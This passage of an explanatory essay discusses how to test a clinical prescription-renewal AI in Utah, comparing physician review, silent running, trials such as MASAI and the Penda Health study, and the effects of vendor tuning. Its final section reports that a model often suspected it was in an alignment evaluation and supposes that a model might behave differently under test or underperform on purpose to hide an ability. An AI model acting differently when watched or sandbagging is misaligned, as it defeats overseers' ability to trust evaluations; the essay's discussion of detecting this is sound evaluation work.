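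The state's reply addresses a concern about patients in the first phase. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates are not enough, which raises the harder question of whether results from that phase can justify the next one. The College wants to know whether the system misses clinically important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or does worse for particular groups of patients. It also warns of automation bias among the physicians checking the system. A reviewer who sees "renew" on the screen before deciding may agree more often than one who decides before seeing it.

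Based on the published figures, the first physician would want more information on about 90 of every 1,000 renewals the system recommends, and the second physician would agree on about 30 of those. In the second phase, all 90 prescriptions could reach the pharmacy before a physician looked at them. Most might do no harm, but if those 30 were wrong, the system would be right 97% of the time. With the values used earlier (1 unit gained when the system is right, 19 lost when it is wrong, and 0.2 lost for a perfect check), a check is worthwhile until the system is right 98.9% of the time. The College therefore has the stronger argument for now, at least for drugs where a mistake does serious harm. If the state decided by medication group, it could relax the checks sooner for allergy tablets.

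### What each kind of test can show

Physician review is only one way to test a system, and each of the others answers a different question.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: fixed questions with known answers | Whether a model can answer questions of that kind | Whether it copes with real patients, who leave things out |
| Retrospective data: past cases | How its decisions compare with past decisions and outcomes | What would have happened under a different decision |
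| Silent running: the system works in the background and nobody sees its advice | How it performs on current cases, with data as they arrive | What people do with its advice |
| Randomised trial: chance decides who gets the system | Whether it changes decisions or outcomes | Rare harms, other hospitals and later versions |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms and gradual decline | Whether the system caused them |

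In Doctronic's first phase, as in silent running, the system can't act alone, but the reviewing physicians see its recommendation and work from information it collected. In a silent trial, a patient's usual physician would decide without seeing the recommendation, and researchers would compare the two decisions afterwards. Where they differed, a panel that didn't know which decision came from the system could judge both against the full health record. This would reveal when the system had failed to collect important information, an omission that a reviewer who reads only its notes could easily miss. Utah has decided not to require that record for renewals, but a study could still obtain it for a sample of patients.

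Silent running can't show whether patients end up better off. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track whether patients get and take their drugs on time, along with safety and costs. Without a comparison group, though, good results might only show that people who sign up for an online service are unusually careful about taking their medication. The state could randomly assign willing patients to start now or three months later and compare the two groups.

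Such trials have to be large when the harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 2% to 1%, a trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group. For a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, it needs about 23,500.

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening, whose main results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, was big enough to study its main outcome, the number of interval cancers, which are rare. These cancers are found between screening rounds and may be ones that screening missed. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

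Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for those screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The interval is so wide because only 175 interval cancers occurred among the 106,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI-supported method no worse if the interval stayed below 1.20, so it passed. The trial didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, at the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings.

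*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health. They tested a language model tool that checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups.

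That last result doesn't prove that the tool failed to help patients, since most people who visit a clinic with a minor illness recover anyway. But fewer recorded errors don't show that patients' health improved. The result also applies to the model combined with the staff's training and the way warnings appeared on screen, so a hospital that installs the same model without them may not get the same benefit.

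### From the test to ordinary use

A system can pass a well-designed test and still do worse afterwards, for example because the test questions leaked into its training data. If a model has memorised 30% of the questions and gets 80% of the others right, it scores 86%, but its accuracy for users will be 80%. The July test of stated confidence used private questions for this reason. Questions written after a model's training also protect against leaks, though they lose their value once published.

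The cases may also get harder. Doctronic's physicians judged that the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the company's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said it can "tune the system" to approve more. Out of 1,000 requests, the system now recommends 720 renewals and passes on 280, about 87 of which the physicians would consider overly cautious referrals. If tuning made the system approve exactly those 87, they would be 11% of all approvals, and the first phase would contain no evidence of how well the tuned system handles them. Tuning is unlikely to be that exact, so the system would probably also approve some of the 193 cases that physicians thought it was right to pass on.

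A tuned system is in effect a new system, but the state's published rules count patients or prescriptions, not software versions, so some of the 250 reviewed cases could come from an older version. TechTarget reports a similar warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar and member of Utah's advisory group on AI in healthcare. She calls it "scope creep" when a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny that the original received. A sensible rule would restart the count after any change that alters more than a small share of decisions on a fixed set of old cases. Gradual changes in the patients call for the continuing calibration checks described earlier.

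The newest difficulty is that models can recognise a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it breaks rules when it has the chance. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. The suspicion doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but the test can't easily rule that out.

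A model's ability to detect that it is being tested is less of a problem for tests of factual advice. A model that has never learned the new blood-pressure guideline can't recall it just by detecting an exam question. And if a model suspects a test during an alignment evaluation, that doesn't show how often it would take an ordinary question about a prescription for a test.

Recognising a test could still affect how a model uses what it has learned. A model that suspects it is being tested might search more thoroughly, decline more doubtful questions or state its confidence more carefully than it does in ordinary use. The test would then overstate its accuracy or calibration in use. The model might also perform worse on purpose if it had reason to hide an ability. A hospital can look for such differences by giving the model the same clinical questions twice, once laid out like an exam and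 once worded like a real message, and comparing accuracy, refusals and stated confidence. Silent running offers better protection because the requests are real and arrive in the usual way, so the model has little to distinguish them from requests whose answers people will act on.
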